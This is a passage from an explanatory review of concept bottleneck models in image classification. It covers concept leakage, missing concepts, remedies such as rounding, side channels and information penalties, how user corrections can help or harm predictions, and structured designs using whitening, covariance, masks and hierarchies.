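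A simple label predictor can also cause leakage. Designers often choose a linear one because people can read its weights. But if the label depends on an animal being "striped or maned, but not both", no weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule. Training then tends to build the missing combination into the concept scores. In seven of the nine groups of models that Parisini and colleagues compared, leakage was higher when the true rule was too complex for the label predictor.

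### Good predictions from irrelevant concepts

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder first, without any information about the task. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor that used their true values could only have reached 50% accuracy. The predictor reached 69% with the encoder's scores.

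This is possible because a concept score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between examples and non-examples, and this distance varies even among images that are all non-examples. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differed most. That position is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

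Mahinpei and colleagues then tested concepts with no meaning. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with the encoder's scores |
|---|---|---|
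| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that used the pixels directly reached 99%. The scores did better than the yes-or-no values each time, but those values also became more informative as their number grew. Answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image reveal a lot about what it shows.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. If flat boundaries can separate the classes in a network's activations, a layer of random concepts will probably keep them separable once the number of concepts is proportional to the number of dimensions, though a hierarchy would need more concepts. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant, especially when there are hundreds or thousands of them.

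In another artificial task, the predicted concepts were more useful than the true ones. A label predictor reached 74.5% accuracy with the true concepts and 95.9% with the encoder's scores, even though the encoder identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. When the researchers restricted the scores to values between 0 and 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that such figures depend on the encoder's design and shouldn't be treated as a property of the concepts.

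### When a concept is missing

"Striped" alone is an incomplete concept set for telling tigers from zebras, so a model can classify them accurately only by using information from outside the concept. Parisini and colleagues describe a medical version of this problem. A model recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If training encodes signs of spread in the value for the grade, a doctor can't check the model's reasoning by checking the grade.

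Mahinpei and colleagues tested the effect of a missing concept with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The label was positive if at least two were true, but the model had only two of the three. Those two agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the third, and a guess is right half the time, so the best possible accuracy from these two concepts alone is 75%. The bottleneck models exceeded 90% when λ was 0.1 or lower. Given one example where the missing concept was true and one where it was false, each of the two remaining concept scores was higher for the first example about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

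Some leakage remained when the model had all three concepts. Each score could still rank examples of the other two concepts correctly more than 60% of the time, although the concepts were unrelated in the data.

Parisini and colleagues found the same effect across five datasets. They removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset and trained models with three levels of λ. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the models with incomplete concept sets leaked more.

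Preventing leakage in such cases can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 additional units reached 73.3%. Those who argue that some leakage is harmless rely partly on results like this.

Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, largely avoid this loss of accuracy. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts hardly changes the models' accuracy. Parisini and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the vectors carry most of the information these models need, whatever the concepts are.

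*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy on bird photographs could be recovered from the concept values shown to the user. For a concept embedding model, the recovered accuracy was 7.2 points lower than the model's own when every bird of a species had the same concept labels, and 15.3 points lower when the labels described individual photographs. For a standard bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 points with the species-level concept labels.

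### Yes-or-no values and extra units

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, so that tigers and zebras both get a 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design. Accuracy was high with the original scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

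Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish 0.51 from 0.99. In the bird audit, rounding lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with the species labels and by 5.1 points with the labels for individual photographs. Rounding doesn't prevent leakage if there are so many concepts that their yes-or-no values alone identify the class, as in the experiment with random boundaries. Rounded values can also leak information through systematic mistakes. For example, if a model missed the stripes on every tiger but not on zebras, its stripe values would separate the two animals perfectly, though in this case the low concept accuracy would reveal the problem.

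Another remedy is a hybrid model, whose extra units might collect the missing information and keep it out of the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues added one such unit to the model with the missing third concept. The unit didn't consistently learn that concept, and in some runs it contained information about the two named ones. The scores for the named concepts still predicted the missing one with a ranking accuracy of 68 to 69%, down from about 75% without the extra unit. The unit is also a side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage in itself. Parisini and colleagues warn that a label predictor can rely on such units so heavily that the model is no more explainable than an ordinary network.

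Mahinpei and colleagues also examined concept whitening, a method that makes the units in a layer uncorrelated. They could still predict any of their three concepts from any of the units. One reason is that correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the number determines the square.

### Penalising everything except the concept

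Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025; ICLR 2026) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the training objective lets a concept layer carry extra information. The concept loss rewards each unit for predicting its concept, but nothing in the objective excludes other information from the unit. For example, 0.90 and 0.99 are both good predictions of "striped", so the difference between them can encode something else. The researchers conclude that a concept layer is not a true bottleneck, even with only one unit per concept.

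A true bottleneck would have to meet a further condition. With zⱼ for the value of unit j, it is:

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0

The unit should carry no information about the photograph beyond whether the concept is present. A model that met this condition exactly would have neither form of leakage that Parisini and colleagues describe.

Almudévar and colleagues propose Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, which add a penalty for violating the condition. Mutual information is hard to calculate in a large network, so the penalty uses a quantity that is never smaller:

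KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

Each unit produces a random value instead of a fixed number. The value is drawn from a distribution, p, that depends on the photograph. A second distribution, q, depends only on whether the concept is present. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much p differs from q and is 0 if they are identical.

Suppose p is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on 0.90 for tigers and 0.99 for zebras. The best q for "striped" is centred halfway between them, at 0.945. If the curves have equal width, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared standard deviation, which is 0.045² / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.41 for both animals. It falls to 0 only if both animals get the same distribution. The randomness also makes very small gaps, such as 0.001, useless to the label predictor, because the standard deviation is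 fifty times as large.

The penalty also determines which value to use in an intervention, because q gives the typical value for a concept that is present or absent.

The penalty can't supply missing information, however. With "striped" as the only concept, a model that met the condition would again have to guess between tigers and zebras. The more incomplete the concept set, the more a strong penalty will reduce accuracy.

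Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, propose a related penalty on all the information the concept layer keeps about the input, while preserving what it keeps about the label. This seems less precisely aimed at leakage, because the method tries to preserve information about the label, which includes the bit that separates tigers from zebras.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises label information in the concept scores. Measured label leakage fell from 0.208 to 0.145, so about 70% of it remained. Leakage between concepts also fell substantially, although the penalty didn't target it. Early in training, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed by predicted class, but later the scores for the three classes examined nearly overlapped.

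### Leakage in four types of model

With real photographs, nobody knows the exact rule that connects the concepts to the label, so it is hard to find out why a model leaks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore created pictures of fictional robots and made their own rule for dividing them into two types. The rule uses features such as head shape, whether the robot has antennae, and whether its feet are pointy or flat.

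The robots' feet come in ten varieties, but only six appear in the training pictures. In one version of the test, the concept set has a concept for each of these six, since people would probably list those after seeing the training pictures. The set is incomplete because 40% of the test robots have feet that none of these concepts describe.

The researchers compared a standard bottleneck and a concept embedding model with a probabilistic model, which represents each concept by a range of possible vectors, and an energy-based model, which trains concept detection and label prediction together. The table shows the two leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers replaced a model's concept values with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. They ran this test only for robots whose predictions were sensitive to the concepts.

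| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts | Change in accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run of each model, so the small difference between the concept embedding and probabilistic models may be due to chance.

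The energy-based model's leakage score is misleading. Unless someone corrects a concept, the model predicts the label from the image without using its concept values, so nothing pushes those values to carry extra information about the label. This is why the model appears almost free of leakage. A user who read the values as an explanation would be misled more seriously than by a leaking bottleneck. When the researchers retrained the model without teaching it any concepts, its accuracy rose by about 8 points. The 6 points it lost after rounding don't measure leakage either, since rounding makes the model start predicting from the concepts instead of the image.

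The score makes the standard bottleneck look worse than it is. Its concept values contained extra information, but the label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values and didn't use that information, so rounding the concept values changed nothing.

A score for the extra information in a concept embedding model can be too low if it is based on the concept probabilities, because the label predictor uses the vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that when they gave the concepts more weight in training, the extra information disappeared from the probabilities, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts.

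Leakage also did not make up for the missing foot concept. A simple classifier trained on the concept embedding model's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information. But a classifier trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30 to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The model's own label predictor had also learned only from familiar feet and made little use of the information.

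Skirzyński and colleagues also tried concept sets that CLIP had labelled or a language model had written. For these, the standard design was a label-free bottleneck, which did depend on leakage. Rounding its concept scores lowered its accuracy by 5 to 11 points on the affected robots, even though rounding did not change which concepts it marked as present or absent.

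## Does correcting a concept improve the prediction?

If a bottleneck model predicts the wrong value for a bird's beak, a user can enter the true value and the model will recompute the species. In the first experiments, such corrections mostly improved the predictions, but later experiments found models whose predictions get worse after a correction.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections with true values from the dataset. For the knee x-rays, they used data they had set aside to decide in advance the order in which to correct the ten features. Correcting only the first two reduced the error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

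For the bird photographs, correcting groups of related concepts in random order raised accuracy substantially, but only after several groups, probably because many of the groups were irrelevant to the photograph being classified.

Correction helped independently trained models the most, because their label predictors had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. After sequential or joint training, a true value may be unlike any the label predictor was trained on.

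Corrections made one model slightly worse. This jointly trained x-ray model gave the concepts a weight of only 0.01, so its concept values had drifted away from the true ones. Corrections also helped less when the x-ray label predictor was linear than when it had three layers, although both versions were about equally accurate beforehand. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it will respond to corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two versions.

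Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the majority vote had given every bird of a species the same labels. A corrected label such as "black wings" therefore also reveals that the bird's species usually has them, which is a hint about which species it is. However, the researchers limited the corrections to body parts visible in the photograph.

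### How a true value can make a prediction worse

Suppose a model computes its output by subtracting the second concept from the first. Neither concept is present, so the correct output is 0. The model wrongly detects both, but the two mistakes cancel out and it still computes 1 − 1 = 0. If a user corrects only the first concept, the output becomes 0 − 1 = −1, which is wrong. Correcting the second as well brings it back to 0.

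The problem in this example arises when two mistakes offset each other and a user fixes only one of them. It doesn't require leakage or a missing concept. Such pairs of mistakes could be common, since a shadow that makes a bird's wings look black may make its back look black too.

Concepts that depend on each other cause a similar problem. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) presents a bottleneck model that compares two brain scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour. Its concepts include the tumour's volume in each scan and the percentage change between the two volumes. Under the clinical criteria the paper follows, growth of 40% or more counts as progression.

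If the model estimates volumes of 10 cm³ and then 15 cm³, the change is 50%. A doctor might correct the second volume to 11 cm³. In a model that predicts the three values separately, the change would stay at 50% and no longer match the volumes. Tarek and colleagues' model recalculates it from the corrected volumes, which gives 10%. This works because arithmetic connects the concepts, but nobody has an exact formula for how a hooked beak relates to a forked tail.

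Correcting concepts can raise average accuracy while also making many correct predictions wrong. In a test reported in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers raised the value of every concept labelled as present in a bird photograph, and accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The edits fixed 60.67% of the wrong predictions but made 9.92% of the correct ones wrong, which is about 143 fixed and 76 spoiled for every 1,000 photographs. On ImageNet, the same procedure fixed about 75 and spoiled about 22 per 1,000.

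### Corrections that erase useful information

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested corrections on their fictional robots. They corrected a concept only when doing so seemed likely to change the prediction. The table shows accuracy when the models had all the concepts that determine a robot's type and every correction was accurate. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
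|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |

Almost all of the standard bottleneck's improvement came from a single correction. The energy-based model initially got worse because, after one correction, it stops predicting from the image and uses its concept values instead. The corrected value is then true, but the others are still uncertain. The model did better than it had without corrections only once all the concepts were correct.

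Correction can't add a concept that is missing from the set. When the set lacked some of the robots' foot shapes, the standard bottleneck was still about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network, even with every concept corrected. The bottleneck identified 92% of the robots whose foot shapes were in the set and 77% of the others.

Label-free bottlenecks lost the most accuracy. On the robots, correcting every concept lowered one such model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Since rounding these models' own scores lowers accuracy by a similar amount, most of the loss comes from overwriting leaked information, whether or not the new value is correct.

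The same thing happened with real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a bottleneck trained on human labels, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free model. These figures come from a single training run. On skin lesions, a model trained on clinicians' labels improved from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% when every concept was corrected.

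### The case for keeping some leakage

Despite these results, Espinosa Zarlenga argues in the 2026 defence of leakage against removing it wherever possible. If the concept set is incomplete, a model without leakage can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because its explanations are free of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes aiming instead for benign leakage, meaning leakage that doesn't interfere with corrections.

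Benign leakage has two conditions. They are easiest to state for a hybrid model, which has concept values ĉ and a side channel z. As before, x is the photograph, y the label and c the true concepts. The first condition is sufficiency:

I(y; z | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The side channel should contain all the information about the label that is in the photograph but not in the true concepts. In the reptile example, that would be the information about scales.

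The second condition is localisation:

I(y; ĉᵢ | z, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here ĉ₋ᵢ means all the concept values except the i-th. Given the rest of the bottleneck, each value should add as much information about the label as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. This condition fails if the side channel duplicates a concept, and such duplication made corrections to earlier hybrids ineffective.

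To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which is the error in the label after every concept has been replaced by its true value:

L_int = E[L(p(c, z), y)]

E is the average over the training data and p is the label predictor. The side channel stays as it was. With the usual error for classification and the best possible label predictor, this loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains:

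H(y | c, z) = H(y | c) − I(y; z | c)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the loss only by putting more information about the label into the side channel, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction sets the concept values exactly and does not change the side channel.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works. If the true beak shape is always available in one unit, using it there is simpler than encoding it again in the side channel. One experiment supports this: an ordinary network trained with the new loss, but without any term rewarding its units for predicting concepts, still developed units that matched concepts. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, the matching unit ranked the photograph with the concept higher about 81%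 of the time.

This loss was used to train the hybrid model with 500 extra units that reached 73.3% on the bird photographs, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with ranking accuracies of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, unlike large hybrids trained without the loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared what the two label predictors relied on by taking the five units with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent bottleneck.

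This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as a model with little leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions. Five hundred small weights can add up to a large effect, and the extra units must matter a lot for the hybrid to be so much more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a model without leakage explains no more and makes many more mistakes.

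### A counterexample to the two conditions

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that localisation and sufficiency don't make corrections safe. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the model's average loss above its level before any correction. They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting its concept can still do any amount of harm.

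The proof constructs such a model. It has one known concept c and one missing concept u, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct output is c + bu, where we can set b to 10. The side channel stores 1 if u differs from the model's prediction of c and 0 if they are the same. The label predictor computes u from this value and the predicted c.

Suppose both concepts, c and u, are 0, so the correct output is 0, but the model predicts 1 for c. Since u differs from this prediction, the side channel stores 1, meaning "different". From these two values, the label predictor correctly computes that u is 0 and outputs 1 + 10 × 0 = 1, which is off by 1. A user then corrects c to 0. The side channel still stores 1, so the label predictor now computes that u is 1 and outputs 0 + 10 × 1 = 10. Correcting the concept has increased the error from 1 to 10.

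If the model gets c wrong 1% of the time, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the model looks almost ideal by the two conditions. Given the true c, the side channel provides all but about 0.08 of the 1 bit needed to determine u. Making mistakes rarer brings this gap closer to zero, and a larger b can make the error from correcting each one as large as we like. The label predictor isn't badly designed, because it decodes the uncorrected values correctly. Correcting c changes the value used to decode the side channel but leaves the side channel itself unchanged.

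The theorem shows that the two conditions do not guarantee good responses to corrections, but it has less bearing on the training loss. The model in the proof has only one concept, so correcting it corrects every concept, and L_int directly penalises the resulting error. A side channel that stored u would bring that loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga's paper had also acknowledged that no property of the concept values and side channel can ensure good responses to corrections, since these depend on the label predictor too, and the proof shows how bad the responses can be when one relies on such properties alone.

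### Harm along the way

The training loss covers only the case in which every concept has been corrected, but a user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct a few and stop. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's additional tests, which used 9 of 85 animal concepts, some models trained with the loss started out more accurate than an independent bottleneck but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected.

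Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each harmful step:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)]

The training procedure corrects a random number of concepts, corrects one more, and compares the losses before and after the extra correction. It applies a penalty only if the loss rises. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because training might otherwise make the concepts less accurate to get smoother corrections.

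They first tried this on artificial data with five known concepts, where they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The more the label depended on unknown concepts, the more often this happened, though the worst harm along the way didn't increase.

For the bird photographs, they drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In the models trained without the additional losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In those trained with L_int, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the new penalty reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before any correction was about 78% for all three models.

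The 91.2% includes orders that did very little harm, because an order counted as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 70% to about 69.6%, and the penalty reduced it to 0.0004. But these are averages over 2,374 photographs, and a small average can hide large changes in both directions, as the spoiled predictions in the multimodal model show.

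The benefit was just as small with L_int, where supplying 50 true values improved the average loss by 0.0019. Corrections had a much larger effect on Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models, but those models used labels that were the same for every bird of a species, so each correction also gave information about the species. Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual photographs. The networks and concept sets also differed, so the labels may not fully explain the difference in results.

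Together, the two papers show that leakage can coexist with useful corrections, and that a good result after correcting every concept doesn't guarantee good results after correcting only some. Anyone who builds such a model therefore has to test partial corrections separately. It is still unclear how much harm a real user would encounter, because every correction in both papers was simulated using the true label, and Verghese and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, whereas a person would choose which ones to check.

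### When the correction is wrong

People also make mistakes, which can reduce the benefit of correcting concepts. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. The standard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when this expert made at most one correction, but only to 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept. Each additional answer could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

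They also let a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, make the corrections after looking at the picture. It was right about as often as the simulated expert, yet prediction accuracy fell slightly, to between 83.5% and 83.9%. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, where it did no better than guessing. The bottleneck couldn't recognise knees either, so this was also the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the language model's answers for that concept with the expert's, the language model's corrections now raised accuracy to as much as 88.5%, and the expert's left it at about 84%.

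A developer might respond by making the label predictor ignore knees. When Skirzyński and colleagues tried this, the model became more accurate before any corrections. But correcting every concept with true values then added only one to two points instead of about eight, so the original model was more accurate after correction.

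## Can a hierarchy, a graph or a set of rules be imposed on the concepts?

In a standard bottleneck model, correcting the value for "hooked beak" doesn't change the value for "forked tail", because nothing connects the two concepts. Researchers have tried to add such connections by learning which concepts occur together, by allowing only certain links between them, or by arranging them in a tree. Others have tried to keep concepts strictly separate.

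In some of these designs, the model uses the structure in its calculations, so correcting a general concept can change the more specific concepts below it and the prediction. In others, researchers work out the structure after training and show it to the user as a diagram, so deleting a line from the diagram doesn't change the model.

### A separate axis for each concept

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give each concept its own axis in one layer of an image classifier. Their method replaces a batch normalisation step. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, while whitening also removes the correlations between units. For activations z with mean μ, it calculates:

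ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much each unit varies and how much each pair of units varies together. After whitening, every unit has a variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.

Rotating the whole space preserves these properties, so the researchers can look for a rotation that gives example images of "airplane" high values on one axis, images of "bed" high values on another, and so on. Training mostly improves the classifier on its normal task, but after every 20 batches of images it also adjusts the rotation. The concept examples can come from a different dataset.

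Chen and colleagues tried this on four networks that classify photographs of scenes. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy had changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. In an ordinary network, activations for images of two different concepts were on average 94% as similar as activations for images of the same concept. Whitening reduced this to 35%, and so separated the concepts much better. When the researchers instead trained a network to recognise the concepts without whitening, the figure was still 85%, which shows that a network can learn to recognise concepts without giving them separate directions.

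The classifier also used the new axes. Shuffling the values on the "airplane" axis made it worse at recognising airfields but not bedrooms. However, the classifier can also use the axes without concept labels, so the labelled ones don't fully explain a prediction. The labels can also be misleading in early layers. In the second layer, the images with the highest "airplane" values mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background, because a network can't recognise airplanes that early.

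Whitening works less well when the concepts are correlated, as airplanes and sky are. Whitened axes are uncorrelated with each other, so no rotation can make both match their concepts exactly. Suppose the correlation between "airplane" and "sky" is 0.8 in a set of photographs. If one axis matched "airplane" perfectly, the other could have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with "sky". Sharing the error equally gives each axis a correlation of about 0.89 with its own concept, but also about 0.45 with the other one.

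Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict. They suggest letting related concepts share a group of correlated axes and separating only the groups from each other. Mahinpei and colleagues found that whitening doesn't rule out leakage, even for unrelated concepts.

### Letting one correction change other concepts

A model can also learn the correlations instead of removing them. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) use a network to predict a joint normal distribution over the scores that a bottleneck model converts into concept probabilities. The distribution has a mean for each concept and a covariance matrix for how the concepts vary together. The label predictor receives yes-or-no values drawn from the resulting probabilities, which limits leakage.

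When a user corrects concept 1, the mean score of concept 2 changes as well:

new μ₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) × (s − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the predicted means, Σ₁₁ is the variance of concept 1, and Σ₂₁ is the covariance of the two concepts. The user only says yes or no, so the model has to choose the score s that represents the correction.

If the model's score for a concept is already above the 95th percentile that Koh and colleagues used for corrections, confirming that the concept is present would lower the score and move related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore use the most favourable score within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept, this is 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.

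Suppose the model gives "hooked beak" a probability of 10% and "forked tail" 30%, or scores of −2.20 and −0.85. Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. If a user confirms the hooked beak, s is −2.20 + 2.58 = 0.38. The score for the tail rises by half of 2.58, to 0.44, or a probability of about 61%. The label predictor receives a value of exactly 1 for the beak.

On the bird photographs, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of the species before any correction, compared with 67.7% for a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no values. It also improved faster when the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first, especially over the first few corrections. An earlier design, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, matched the stochastic model only when nearly all the concepts were correct, and took 15 times as long to make predictions.

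Some of this advantage may come from the species-level bird labels, which let the model learn which concepts belong to the same species. The correlations might be weaker with labels for individual photographs.

A wrong correction can also spread to other concepts. If a user mistakenly confirms a hooked beak, the value for the tail gets worse too. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave the question of how to handle uncertain users to future work.

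The covariance matrix can be different for each photograph or the same for all of them. A single matrix is easier to show to a user as a map of related concepts, but its accuracy on the birds was lower, at 68.2%. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix to an existing bottleneck model without retraining the whole model.

The same approach can be used to update a side channel. In the counterexample by Verghese and colleagues, correcting a concept made the prediction worse because the side channel didn't change with it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes the side channel's units in the same normal distribution as the concepts, so a correction moves them by the formula above. This can only help if the units are related to the concepts, since they wouldn't move otherwise, and don't duplicate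 them, since duplicates would add no information.

Marcou and colleagues tested models with 20 such units after reducing the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and a set of animal concepts from 85 to 9. They report that their models were more accurate than competing designs and that corrections remained effective. But their training loss, like Espinosa Zarlenga's, doesn't directly penalise harm from partial corrections.

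### Permitting only certain links

A designer who already knows how the concepts are related can build those relations into the model. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* with a graph of permitted links. In one example, which classifies pictures of clothing, "clothes" links to "tops", which links to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. A link can run in one direction, as in this hierarchy, or in both directions between concepts that merely occur together, such as the colours of different parts of a bird's wing.

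The model stores the graph as two tables of zeros and ones, called masks, one for links between concepts and one for links from concepts to classes. It multiplies each weight in the network by the matching mask entry. Suppose training would give "tops" a weight of 2.0 for the class T-shirt and "shoes" a weight of 0.7. If the mask entries are 1 and 0, the weights become 2.0 and 0, and the value for "shoes" cannot affect the T-shirt score.

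The model can also follow simple rules. For concepts that exclude each other, such as "clothes" and "goods", it converts the scores into values that add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 1. The rule that every top is a piece of clothing is harder to guarantee. The mask lets the features for "clothes" influence the value for "tops", but training determines how, so a picture could still get a high value for "tops" and a low one for "clothes". The designer supplies all of these rules, and the model doesn't learn new ones.

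The clothing data also provides a test for leakage. With only eight concepts, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values, so a model that used only the true concepts could reach at most 60% accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues treat any accuracy above that as leakage, and a standard bottleneck reached 91.2%. The table shows their model without a side channel, with different parts of the structure switched on.

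| Restricted links | Exclusive values add up to 1 | Accuracy | Points above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between concepts | No | 90.3% | 30.3 |
| Between concepts | Yes | 67.6% | 7.6 |
| From concepts to classes | No | 57.3% | 0 |
| From concepts to classes | Yes | 57.3% | 0 |
| Both | No | 57.4% | 0 |
| Both | Yes | 57.1% | 0 |

Restricting the links to the classes made the biggest difference, but leakage is still possible. T-shirts and pullovers both depend on "tops", and the model could separate them by small differences in that value. It evidently didn't do this much, or accuracy would have risen above 60%. But a model below that limit can still leak some information, and the researchers could run the test only on this dataset.

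To recover the lost accuracy, Kalampalikis and colleagues add a side channel with one number per class. During training, they switch the whole channel off at random so that the model also learns to rely on its concepts. The complete model reached 92.4% accuracy on the clothing data, compared with 92.7% for an ordinary network. The side channel's numbers varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which can't be identified from the concepts, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which can. This is good evidence that the channel mostly supplied information missing from the concepts.

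Switching the channel off more often made the model depend more on its concepts and improved its response to corrections. But unlike the side channel of Marcou and colleagues, this one stays the same when a user corrects a concept.

The results on birds were less clear. The model with the graph and side channel identified 72.9% of the species, compared with 73.8% for a standard bottleneck and 70.6% for a stochastic one. It predicted 86.8% of the concepts correctly, more than the standard model's 80.9% but less than the stochastic model's 90.3%. Some corrections lowered the accuracy of both the standard and the stochastic model.

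The model follows the designer's graph even if it is wrong. In a graph for recognising smiles, "high cheekbones" leads to "narrow eyes" but not the other way round. Good accuracy doesn't confirm that direction, because the same data might fit a graph with the link reversed.

### General concepts and sub-concepts

Hierarchies usually require labels at every level, which take a lot of work to produce. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, need labels only for general concepts such as "contains vegetables". They first train an ordinary concept embedding model and collect the vectors that represent this concept in different pictures. They then use sparse autoencoders to find recurring directions in these vectors, one of which might correspond to "contains onions". Finally, they label the pictures that activate each direction and train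 a second model on the general and specific labels together.

They also look for sub-concepts among the pictures without vegetables. In the second model, the probability of the general concept is:

p = ½ (p₊ + 1 − p₋)

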